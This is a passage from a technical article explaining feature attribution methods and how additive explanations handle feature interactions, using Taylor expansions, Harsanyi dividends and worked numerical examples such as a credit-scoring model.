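# Feature interactions and the faithfulness of additive explanations

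## Feature attributions and the claims they make

A feature attribution is a number that expresses how much one part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method produces such a number for every part of the input, and the people who build, audit or use the model read these numbers as an explanation, for example that certain pixels led an image classifier to the label "dog", or that a debt led a credit model to reject an applicant. Attribution is a form of post-hoc explanation, which means probing a finished model's behaviour from outside. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, contrast it with using models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. Attributions may also be used in legal documents. A creditor in the United States who turns down a loan application must send the applicant an adverse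 action notice with the "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a US bank's proposal to pick those reasons by attribution scores.

A model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a number f(x). For a classifier with many classes, f(x) is the score of the class being explained. A feature is any unit that receives an attribution: an input variable such as income, a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word), or an activation (a number that a neural network computes on the way to its output).

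Attributions also need a baseline, a reference input b against which the contributions at x are measured. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify this by noting that when people blame something on a cause, they have in mind a situation in which that cause was absent. For object recognition, Sundararajan et al. suggest a black image as the baseline. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 580 points and the average applicant 650. With the average applicant as the baseline, a method has to account for the 70-point shortfall, and it might attribute −45 to existing debt, −30 to income and +5 to years in the current job.

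### Five ways to compute the scores

Several methods start from the gradient. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output in feature i, that is, the rate at which f changes when xᵢ moves a little and all other features stay where they are. The gradient is the list of all n slopes. *Gradient times input* multiplies each slope at x by the value of the feature, so that a feature scores high when it is large and the output is steep in it:

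φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

The formula has a baseline of zero built in; for any other baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ takes the place of xᵢ.

*Occlusion* needs no derivatives. It sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses an early version, covering one region of a photograph after another with a grey square. The probability of the correct class falls sharply when the square hides the object. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues tried different sizes of square on one image, and only the larger ones produced a map that concentrated on the main subject.

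A slope at x can miss a change that happened on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output has risen by 1 since the baseline. Their own method, *Integrated Gradients*, therefore averages the slope along the straight line from b to x:

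φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

In practice, practitioners approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations along the line. Results can depend heavily on the baseline b. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports quality scores for Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, where higher is better. The score was 0.156 with a black image as baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

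The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Let v(S) stand for the output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The factorials have a simple meaning: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how much the output changes when feature i enters, and take the average. What "present" means is left to the user. The simplest choice keeps the values from x for the features in S and sets the rest to the baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who introduced the SHAP family of methods, define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known values of the features in S, so their contributions count from the average prediction. According to Sarpong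 and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this is often the most consequential modelling choice in the Shapley family.

*LIME*, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model to the large one. It switches random selections of features off (for images, it greys out patches of similar pixels), records the model's outputs, and looks for the weights that reproduce those outputs best:

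minimise Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here z is a string of ones and zeros that marks which features are on, f(z) is the model's output for the corresponding altered input, π(z) gives more weight to samples close to x, and Ω(g) keeps the non-zero weights few enough for a person to read. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

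### The additive form and completeness

Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME, Shapley-based scores and several other methods share the form of g above, which is a constant plus one contribution for each feature that is present. An explanation of this form is called an additive explanation. The constant φ₀ stands for the output with every feature absent, which is f(b) under the baseline convention.

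If the sum is to come out right when every feature is present, the scores must satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness; other names for it are summation-to-delta, efficiency and local accuracy. Integrated Gradients has it by construction, and so do Shapley values when absent features take their baseline values. Scores from occlusion and gradient times input need not add up this way, and LIME's fit only approximates the output. Completeness matters most when someone uses the output as a quantity, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of insurance premiums computed from credit data. In the invented loan case, −45, −30 and +5 add up to the missing 70 points.

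Attributions can add up to the correct total and still divide it differently among the features. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line between the baseline and the input, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either is "somewhat subjective".

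An explanation can also be additive when the model is not. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) describes the generalized additive model, which in its basic form is a sum of single-feature functions, f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Few neural networks have that structure, but anyone can compute one score per feature for any network at any input, and those scores will look no different from the scores of an additive model.

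### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry about a judge who is given a prediction of reoffending and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

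An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat-map marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when punctuation is marked, and would perform better, although the marks are unrelated to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly proposed measuring how well LIME's linear fit matches the model on the sampled inputs and showing that figure to the user.

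A model's "reasoning process" is hard to measure, so later definitions are based on behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs, because otherwise the test measures how the model reacts to kinds of input it was not trained on.

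The choice of interventions makes a large difference. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established tests. Infidelity perturbs the input at random and squares the difference between the output change predicted by the scores and the actual change. Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation selects and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes sharply. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Faithfulness is therefore best understood as agreement between an explanation and a model for a stated kind of claim.

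The agreement concerns only the model. A large attribution on debt means that the bank's function depends on the debt entry in a certain way. Sarpong and Commey, like Enouen and Liu, warn that attributions need further causal assumptions before they can be used to answer questions about the world, such as whether an applicant who pays off the debt will become a safer borrower.

### Three claims behind one list of scores

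Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is partly because the methods' scores measure different things. *Null importance* (2026), which applies five methods to images of handwritten digits, traces such differences to what each method treats as an unimportant pixel. A list of scores can imply at least three claims about a model.

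The *small-change claim* is that if one feature changes slightly from its value at x and the others stay fixed, the output changes at the rate given by the score. The *division claim* is that each score is one feature's share of f(x) − f(b), the total change in output from the baseline b to x.

Ancona and colleagues separate these two claims with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. An extra dollar in x₂ brings almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in x₁, so x₂ matters more for the next decision. But if the investor put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and x₂ for $10,000, so the ranking reverses. Both rankings are correct, but their units differ. As *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points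 out, a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a share in units of output. For some methods, the small-change claim is the wrong one to test. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values have no connection with the gradient at x and do not approximate the function near x.

The *removal claim* asks for much more. It holds when, for every set S of features, the scores in S add up to the change that follows from removing all of S at once:

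Σ φᵢ over i in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S replaced by their baseline values)

Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n when it holds for all sets of n features. When S is the full set, the property is completeness. If the removal claim holds for every set, then starting at the baseline and adding only the features in S changes the output by the sum of their scores. People make the removal claim without noticing. An applicant who reads −45 for debt and −30 for income will probably conclude that average debt and average income together would have earned 75 more points. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the same assumption behind heat-maps in general, that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, and they decline to endorse it.

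The same scores can be right about small changes to the features but wrong about removing them. The simplest function that shows this is f = x₁x₂. At x = (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 6, the slopes are 3 and 2, and gradient times input gives each feature a score of 6. These scores are exact for small changes, since raising either feature by 1 per cent raises the output by 1 per cent of 6. But they predict a drop of 12 when both features are set to zero, and the output drops by only 6. No other pair of scores would correctly predict every removal either, because the output drops by 6 whether x₁, x₂ or both are removed.

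The slope in x₁ equals x₂, so the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The slope is 3 at this input and would be 0 if x₂ were 0. An ordinary second derivative measures curvature, or how the slope in a feature changes as that same feature changes, as in x₂². A mixed derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ changes. For x₁x₂, both ordinary second derivatives are zero and the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The function is a straight line in each feature alone, but no sum of one-feature curves can reproduce it. A credit model behaves this way if an extra thousand dollars of debt lowers a low earner's score by more points than a high earner's.

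A slightly larger function, f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂, contains all of these ingredients. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 12 at x = (1, 2). The linear term contributes 2, the curved term 4 and the product 6. The slopes at x are 8 and 7, the second derivative in x₂ is 2, and the mixed derivative is 3. The product contributes only when both features differ from the baseline. A Taylor expansion, which writes the output change as a sum of terms built from derivatives, lists this contribution as a separate term.

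## Interaction terms in a Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion reconstructs a function from its derivatives at a single point. In one variable it reads

f(x) = f(b) + f′(b)(x − b) + ½ f″(b)(x − b)² + …

The first derivative supplies a straight-line estimate of the change from b to x, and the later terms correct that estimate for the bend of the curve. A function of several features has the same kind of expansion about its baseline, except that the corrections also contain products of different features:

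f(x) = f(b) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b) · (xᵢ − bᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(b) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) + …

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, write every term of the full expansion in a single form. Each term has a list of whole numbers κ = (κ₁, …, κₙ), where κᵢ is the number of times the term differentiates f with respect to xᵢ:

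I(κ) = 1 / (κ₁! ⋯ κₙ!) · ∂^(κ₁ + … + κₙ) f(b) / (∂x₁^κ₁ ⋯ ∂xₙ^κₙ) · (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ ⋯ (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ

The term with κ = (2, 1), for example, is the derivative taken twice in x₁ and once in x₂, multiplied by (x₁ − b₁)²(x₂ − b₂) / 2. The order of a term is the sum of its κᵢ, which is 3 here.

### Sorting the terms

For an explanation, the features in a term matter more than its order. If only one κᵢ is above zero, the term depends on a single feature. The first-order term is linear in that feature, the higher-order terms describe curvature, and together they make up the single-feature effect ψ(i). If two or more κᵢ are above zero, the term is mixed. It multiplies a mixed derivative by distances from the baseline, so it is zero when any of its features is at the baseline.

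In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), the expansion stops at second order because f is itself a polynomial of degree two. It has one term of each type:

| Term | Type | Value at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | first-order | 2 |
| x₂² | higher-order, one feature | 4 |
| 3x₁x₂ | mixed | 6 |

The slopes at the baseline are 2 in x₁ and 0 in x₂, so the first-order estimate of the output change is 2 · 1 + 0 · 2 = 2. The output rises by 12, so the first-order remainder, which is the output change minus this estimate, is 10. Of this, 4 comes from the curvature in x₂ and 6 from the interaction.

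Both parts come from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. In this example, its diagonal entries are 0 and 2, and the mixed derivative 3 appears in both off-diagonal positions, (1, 2) and (2, 1). The diagonal contributes ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, and the off-diagonal entries contribute ½ · (3 + 3) · 1 · 2 = 6.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) splits the Hessian into the same two parts, but expands about the input x and works back towards the baseline. The linear estimate of the output change now uses the slopes at the input, which give 8 · 1 + 7 · 2 = 22. This is 10 too high, and the same 4 and 6 account for the error, now with the opposite sign. The estimate counts the interaction twice, once in the slope of each feature, whereas the linear estimate at the baseline leaves it out.

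### The interaction effect J(S)

For any set S of two or more features, the interaction effect J(S) is the sum of all terms that contain exactly the features in S:

J(S) = Σ I(κ), over all κ with κᵢ > 0 for every i in S and κᵢ = 0 for every other i

J({1, 2}) thus includes the terms in x₁x₂, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂³ and so on. A single Hessian entry can omit most of this interaction effect. For the function x₁²x₂², the Hessian at (0, 0) is all zeros, but the interaction effect at (1, 2) is 4.

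Every term of the expansion contains some set of features, so the groups add up to the whole output:

f(x) = f(b) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ J(S), where the last sum runs over all S with at least two features

Nobody can add up infinitely many derivatives of a neural network. Fortunately, Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals a quantity that requires no derivatives, the *Harsanyi dividend*. In game theory, this dividend is the part of a group's payoff that goes beyond what the smaller groups within it already produce. Let x_T stand for a masked input, one that keeps the features in T at their values in x and sets all others to the baseline. Then

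J(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(x_T), over all subsets T of S, including the empty one

The proof uses the fact that mixed terms vanish at the baseline. In the masked input x_T, every feature outside T has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, which removes every term that contains such a feature. The terms whose features all lie in T keep their values. The output is therefore

f(x_T) = f(b) + the sum of ψ(i) for i in T + the sum of J(S) for all S inside T

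These equations have only one solution, and it comes from working upwards from small sets. With one feature present, ψ(1) = f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂). With two features present, the only unknown left is their interaction:

J({1, 2}) = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂)

The last term has a plus sign because each of the two subtractions removes the baseline output, which should be removed only once. In the running example, the four outputs are 12, 2, 4 and 0, which gives 12 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 6, as in the table.

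Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove the same equality in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. They start from statistics, where the alternating sum is a standard way to decompose a function. They attribute its uniqueness to a result Gian-Carlo Rota published in 1964, meaning that no other set of numbers, one per subset, reproduces the outputs of all masked inputs by addition.

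In an example from Deng and colleagues, a scene classifier scores "study room" by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). The output is 5 when all three objects are present, 3 when the book is present but the desk or lamp is missing, and 0 when the book is absent. The alternating sum over three, two, one and no objects present is 5 − (3 + 3 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 2, the coefficient of the triple product. The same calculation gives 0 for each pair. For example, the book and desk together score no more than the book alone.

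Deng and colleagues interpret an interaction effect as an AND pattern, such as eye, nose and mouth in a face-recognition network, where masking any one of the three removes the effect. This describes the term correctly, but the model's own logic may not be an AND. For example, a model that computes the OR of two binary features outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. As a polynomial, it is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so at (1, 1) the interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The negative sign means that the features are redundant, because once one is present, the other adds nothing. A positive sign means that together they add more to the output than the sum of their separate effects.

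### The mixed derivative over a rectangle

The four-output formula for a pair also follows directly from calculus, without a Taylor series. Hold x₂ at some value v and let x₁ move from b₁ to the input value. The output change is the integral of the slope:

f(x₁, v) − f(b₁, v) = ∫ ∂f/∂u(u, v) du, for u from b₁ to x₁

The size of this change may depend on v. To see by how much, evaluate the left side at v = x₂ and at v = b₂, and subtract. The left side becomes the alternating sum of four outputs. On the right, the difference between the slope at x₂ and the slope at b₂ is itself the integral of a derivative, the derivative of the slope with respect to v. The result is

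f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂) = ∫∫ ∂²f/∂u∂v(u, v) du dv

where u runs from b₁ to x₁ and v from b₂ to x₂. The four outputs belong to the corners of a rectangle with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. The interaction effect of a pair is the mixed derivative added up over this rectangle. In the running example the mixed derivative is 3 everywhere and the rectangle has sides 1 and 2, so the interaction is 3 · 2 = 6.

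Any other features stay at their baseline values. For a larger set S, applying the same argument once per feature gives J(S) as an integral over a box with one side for each feature in S. The integrand is the derivative of f taken once with respect to each of those features.

The identity shows why the 6 differs from the rest of the output change. In the four-corner difference of a sum of one-feature functions, g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + c, each of the terms g₁(x₁), g₁(b₁), g₂(x₂) and g₂(b₂) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the constant appears twice with each sign, so everything cancels. Such a sum therefore has no interaction, however nonlinear its functions are. The additive function 2x₁ + x₂² reproduces the running example exactly at three corners, including the 4 that comes from curvature, and falls short by 6 at the fourth. Other additive functions can spread the error over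 several corners, but none can match all four. An explanation with one curve per feature could therefore recover the 4 in the first-order remainder of 10, but no such explanation could recover the 6.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, prove the converse for features that take only two values each. If the four-corner difference is zero, some sum of one-feature functions fits all four corners. With continuous features, a zero difference at a single input does not prove that the model is additive. For example, the function x₁x₂(x₂ − 2) has mixed derivative 2x₂ − 2, which is negative below x₂ = 1 and positive above it. Measured from (0, 0), the interaction effect is −1 at (1, 1) but 0 at (1, 2), where the negative and positive parts cancel. A proof of additivity therefore has to cover every rectangle, although one non-zero difference is enough to rule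 additivity out. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2023) states that a function splits into a sum exactly when its mixed derivative is zero everywhere, and that tests for this property check whether the four-corner difference of a rectangle is zero.

The difference is also useful outside attribution. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, uses it to measure in one number how much two features interact in their effect on a reward. The corners are at the values 0.1 and 0.9 of each feature, rather than at a baseline and an explained input.

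### When the Taylor series fails

A Taylor series uses only derivatives at the baseline, and it may not converge at the input. Many classifiers turn a score z into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose Taylor series about 0 converges only when z lies between −π and π. Consider a model that outputs σ(x₁ + x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). At z = 5 the series diverges, so J({1, 2}) is undefined as a sum of Taylor terms. The model's outputs are still 0.993 with both features present, 0.881 with only x₁, 0.953 with only x₂, and 0.5 with neither, which gives an alternating sum of −0.34.

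The integral gives the same −0.34, because it requires only that the second derivatives exist and are continuous on the rectangle. It uses the mixed derivative at every point between baseline and input, whereas a Taylor series extrapolates from one point.

Some models have no Taylor expansion. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂, which includes the baseline (0, 0). The alternating sum is still easy to compute. At the input (1, 3), it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the entire output is interaction. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree on this function because they split the interaction differently. Networks built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, have the same kind of kink. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to these networks and offer a smooth approximation instead.

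It is therefore better to define J(S) as the alternating sum and use the Taylor terms to understand it. Rieger and Wendland (2024) state the theorem that justifies this in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension*. Every continuous function on a box can be written as a sum with one term per set of features, and the alternating sum computes each term. This decomposition is the only one in which a term is zero whenever one of its features is at the baseline.

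### How many terms there are

A model with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and 2ⁿ subsets. An interaction needs at least two features, so 2ⁿ − n − 1 of the subsets can carry one. With 10 features there are 45 pairs and 1,013 possible interactions, and with 20 features there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible interactions. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 10²³⁶ subsets.

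Computing a single interaction effect also takes more evaluations of the function as its set grows. *Infinite-dimensional integration and the multivariate decomposition method* (2015) gives the number as up to 2^|S|, which means up to four runs of the model for a pair, eight for a triple and 1,024 for a set of ten features. Even if someone computed all the terms, the complete list would be hard to interpret because, as Fumagalli and colleagues note, it has so many coefficients. A list of n scores is appealing because it is much shorter.

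However, most of the possible terms may be zero. In *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) draw a graph in which the features are points and a line joins two features if their mixed derivative is nonzero somewhere. They prove that J(S) can be nonzero only if a line joins every pair of features in S. Suppose 20 features fall into four groups of five, and features interact only within their group. Each group then has at most 2⁵ − 5 − 1 = 26 interactions, so there are at most 104 in total instead of about a million.

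It is less clear whether the interactions in a real network involve only pairs of features. Deng and colleagues could not enumerate all the terms either, so in an experiment on handwritten digits they used only the first- and second-order terms to predict the scores of seven attribution methods. They then compared the predictions with the actual scores. For a small three-layer network with smooth (sigmoid) units, the average error was at most 2.69 per cent. This gives some support for considering only pairs, but the test was mild. Deng and colleagues made each baseline by adding random noise to the input. If the noise was small, the baseline was close to the input, and high-order terms shrink fastest as that distance decreases. Baselines such as a black image or an average applicant are usually much further from the input.

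### Moving the baseline

The size of an interaction depends on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ and the input (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives an interaction effect of 6. With the baseline (1, 1), the four outputs are 6, 2, 3 and 1, and the effect drops to 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general formula. For a product term βx₁x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂), the interaction effect is β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which is the mixed derivative times the area of the rectangle between the baseline and the input. For x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), the output rises by 6 from the baseline (0, 0), and all of this is interaction because changing either feature alone has no effect. Moving the baseline to (1, 1) shifts part of the interaction to the single features. The output then rises by only 5, of which x₁ alone contributes 1, x₂ alone contributes 2 and the interaction contributes 2.

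The choice of baseline can even change the sign of the interaction effect. The input (2, 3) has a lower x₁ and a higher x₂ than the baseline (3, 1), so the interaction effect is (2 − 3)(3 − 1) = −2. If a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, as x₁ does with the baseline (2, 0), every interaction involving that feature is zero.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that when the baseline is a black image, white pixels are far from their baseline values and black pixels are close to theirs. Attributions therefore favour white pixels even when the object in the picture is black. Interactions are affected too, since any set containing a perfectly black pixel has an interaction effect of zero. Deng and colleagues recommend averaging over several baselines close to the input.

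Averaging replaces a single baseline with a distribution of baselines. Ba and colleagues show that if the baseline is distributed uniformly over the whole box of possible inputs, the averaged interaction terms are those of the *functional ANOVA*, a decomposition statisticians use to divide up a function's variance. The distribution still has to be chosen, and when features are correlated, some choices give even a purely linear model an interaction term.

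### Changing the scale of the output

A model that outputs exp(x₁ + x₂) has an interaction between x₁ and x₂. When the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the interaction effect is e³ − e − e² + 1 ≈ 10.98, out of a total change of e³ − 1 ≈ 19.09. The logarithm of the output is x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. Taking the logarithm removes the interaction from any product of positive one-feature functions, because it turns products into sums. For example, x₁x₂ becomes log x₁ + log x₂ for positive inputs.

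Two analysts could explain the same prediction of the same classifier, one using logits and the other probabilities, and reach opposite conclusions about whether its features interact. The model σ(x₁ + x₂) gives a probability, while its *logit*, the score before the logistic function, is x₁ + x₂. At the input (2, 3), the features contribute 2 and 3 to the logit, so an additive explanation of the logit is exact. In probabilities, x₁ alone raises the output from 50 to 88 per cent, and x₂ alone raises it from 50 to 95 per cent. Adding these gains of 38 and 45 percentage points to the original 50 per cent would give 133 per cent. The actual output is 99.3 per cent, so the interaction is −34 points.

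Both analysts are mathematically right about the function they chose. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) explicitly allows f to be either the model's output or that output after a further function h, known in statistics as a link function, is applied.

Some interactions remain under any increasing rescaling of the output. Suppose that raising x₁ raises the output when x₂ is low and lowers it when x₂ is high. An increasing function of the output preserves the direction of every change, so this reversal persists after rescaling. In an additive model, the direction of x₁'s effect cannot depend on x₂, so no increasing function of the output makes this model additive.

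A smooth change of the output's scale cannot remove the interaction in the running example either, even though the output increases with both features throughout the rectangle. The slopes are 2 + 3x₂ in x₁ and 3x₁ + 2x₂ in x₂. Changing the scale multiplies both slopes by the same number at each point, so their ratio stays the same. In an additive model, this ratio is a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. In the running example, the ratio is (2 + 3x₂)/(3x₁ + 2x₂), which cannot be written as such a product because its denominator does not factor that way.

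### Changing the features

The function (x₁ + x₂)² equals x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. At the input (1, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), its output is 9, of which x₁ alone contributes 1, x₂ alone contributes 4, and their interaction contributes 4. Rotating the coordinate axes by 45 degrees gives the new features u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In these coordinates the function is 2u², which depends only on u and has no interaction term.

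Rotating the axes also makes the product x₁x₂ additive, since it equals (u² − v²)/2, a sum of two one-feature functions. The same is possible for every polynomial of degree two, because its Hessian is the same at every point and a standard theorem of linear algebra guarantees a rotation that sets all the off-diagonal entries to zero. The running example therefore becomes additive along suitable axes, although no change of output scale could make it so. Its first-order remainder is still 10, because neither the output nor the linear estimate depends on the axes. But the division into 4 and 6 applies only to the original features, since along the new axes the whole 10 is single-feature curvature.

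For other functions the Hessian changes from point to point, and in general no single rotation makes its off-diagonal entries zero everywhere. Ba and colleagues developed a method that uses gradients and Hessians at a sample of points. It first identifies directions in which the function does not change, then searches for the rotation that leaves as few interacting pairs as possible. One of their examples is a sum of two sine waves that run diagonally to the axes. The slope in x₁ varies with x₂, so the features interact, but after a rotation of 45 degrees each wave depends on only one of the new features.

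Rescaling features one at a time has no effect on J(S). Whether a bank records income in dollars, in thousands of dollars or as a logarithm, the four corners remain the same four applicants with the same four outputs. Rescaling can change the curvature, however. If z = x₂² replaces x₂ in the running example, the function becomes 2x₁ + z + 3x₁√z, with z = 4 at the input. The slopes at the baseline are now 2 and 1, so the first-order estimate rises from 2 to 2 · 1 + 1 · 4 = 6, and the remainder falls from 10 to 6. The 4 points of curvature disappear because they came from how x₂ was recorded, while the 6 points of interaction remain.

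### Whether interactions are arbitrary

An interaction effect thus depends on the choice of baseline, output scale and set of features. Someone who prefers plain lists of scores might object that interactions are therefore artefacts of the analyst's choices, and that an explanation can omit them without losing anything real.

This objection applies equally to the scores. When the baseline of x₁x₂ moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the single-feature effects changed from 0 and 0 to 1 and 2. The scores also change when the output is a probability instead of a logit, or when the features are u and v instead of x₁ and x₂. Anyone who publishes a list of attributions relative to a baseline has already chosen the baseline, the output scale and the features. Those choices also fix the interaction effects, because the outputs of the masked inputs determine every J(S) uniquely.

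The baseline also has less influence than the example of 6 and 2 suggests. Changing it changes only the rectangle over which the model's mixed derivative is integrated. This can shrink an interaction at a particular input, or make it zero there, but it cannot turn an interacting model into an additive one. Rieger and Wendland show that if a function has any decomposition in which no term contains both x₁ and x₂, then the alternating sums that involve both are zero for every input and every baseline. For two features, the converse follows immediately. If the alternating sum from one baseline is zero for every input, the function is a sum of one-feature functions.

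Whether an interaction exists depends on the output scale and the features, and an analyst may legitimately choose both. If a model is additive in its logits, an additive explanation of the logits is exactly right, and interactions in the probabilities are no objection to it. But the explanation then applies only to the logits, so a reader who takes the contributions 2 and 3 as shares of a probability will draw false conclusions.

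The choice of features is similarly limited by who needs the explanation. A credit model might well become additive if its features are two blends of debt and income, and each blend would then have its own exact score. But an applicant who wants to know what would have happened with less debt and the same income would have to change both blends at once.

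## How attribution methods treat interaction terms

A list with one score per feature has no entry for J(S). An attribution method can leave the interaction out, add it in full to the score of every feature involved, or divide it among those features. The resulting lists have the same format but different totals. In the running example, the output rises by 12, but the scores sum to between 2 and 22, depending on the method.

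### One formula for fourteen methods

Deng and colleagues prove that the scores of fourteen widely used methods all have the form

φᵢ = Σ w(i, j) · ψ(j) + Σ w(i, S) · J(S)

where the first sum runs over all features j and the second over all sets S of two or more features. The weight w(i, j) is the fraction of feature j's single-feature effect that the method assigns to feature i, and w(i, S) is the fraction of the interaction effect J(S) that it assigns to feature i. For f = 2x₁ + x₂² + 3x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the single-feature effects are 2 and 4 and the interaction effect is 6, so two methods can disagree about x₁ only by weighting these three numbers differently.

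The proofs apply to the whole model for gradient times input, occlusion, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and their close relatives. Five of the fourteen methods pass scores back from a network's output to its input. For these, the proofs apply only to a single step between neighbouring layers, so Deng and colleagues left them out of their numerical test.

### The gradient at either end

In the running example, the first-order estimate at the baseline gives scores of 2 and 0, and neither includes the interaction. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) describe heat-maps of this kind in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Most higher-order terms involve several pixels, which makes them harder to assign to single pixels, so Montavon and colleagues keep only the first-order terms "for simplicity".

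Gradient times input uses the slopes at the input instead, which gives scores of 8 and 14 and a total of 22.

The straight line from the baseline to the input passes through the points (t, 2t), with t running from 0 to 1, and the output along it is 2t + 10t². The output therefore rises at a rate of 2 + 20t, which is 2 at the start, 22 at the end and 12 on average. One estimate is too low because it applies the starting rate to the whole line, and the other is too high because it applies the final rate.

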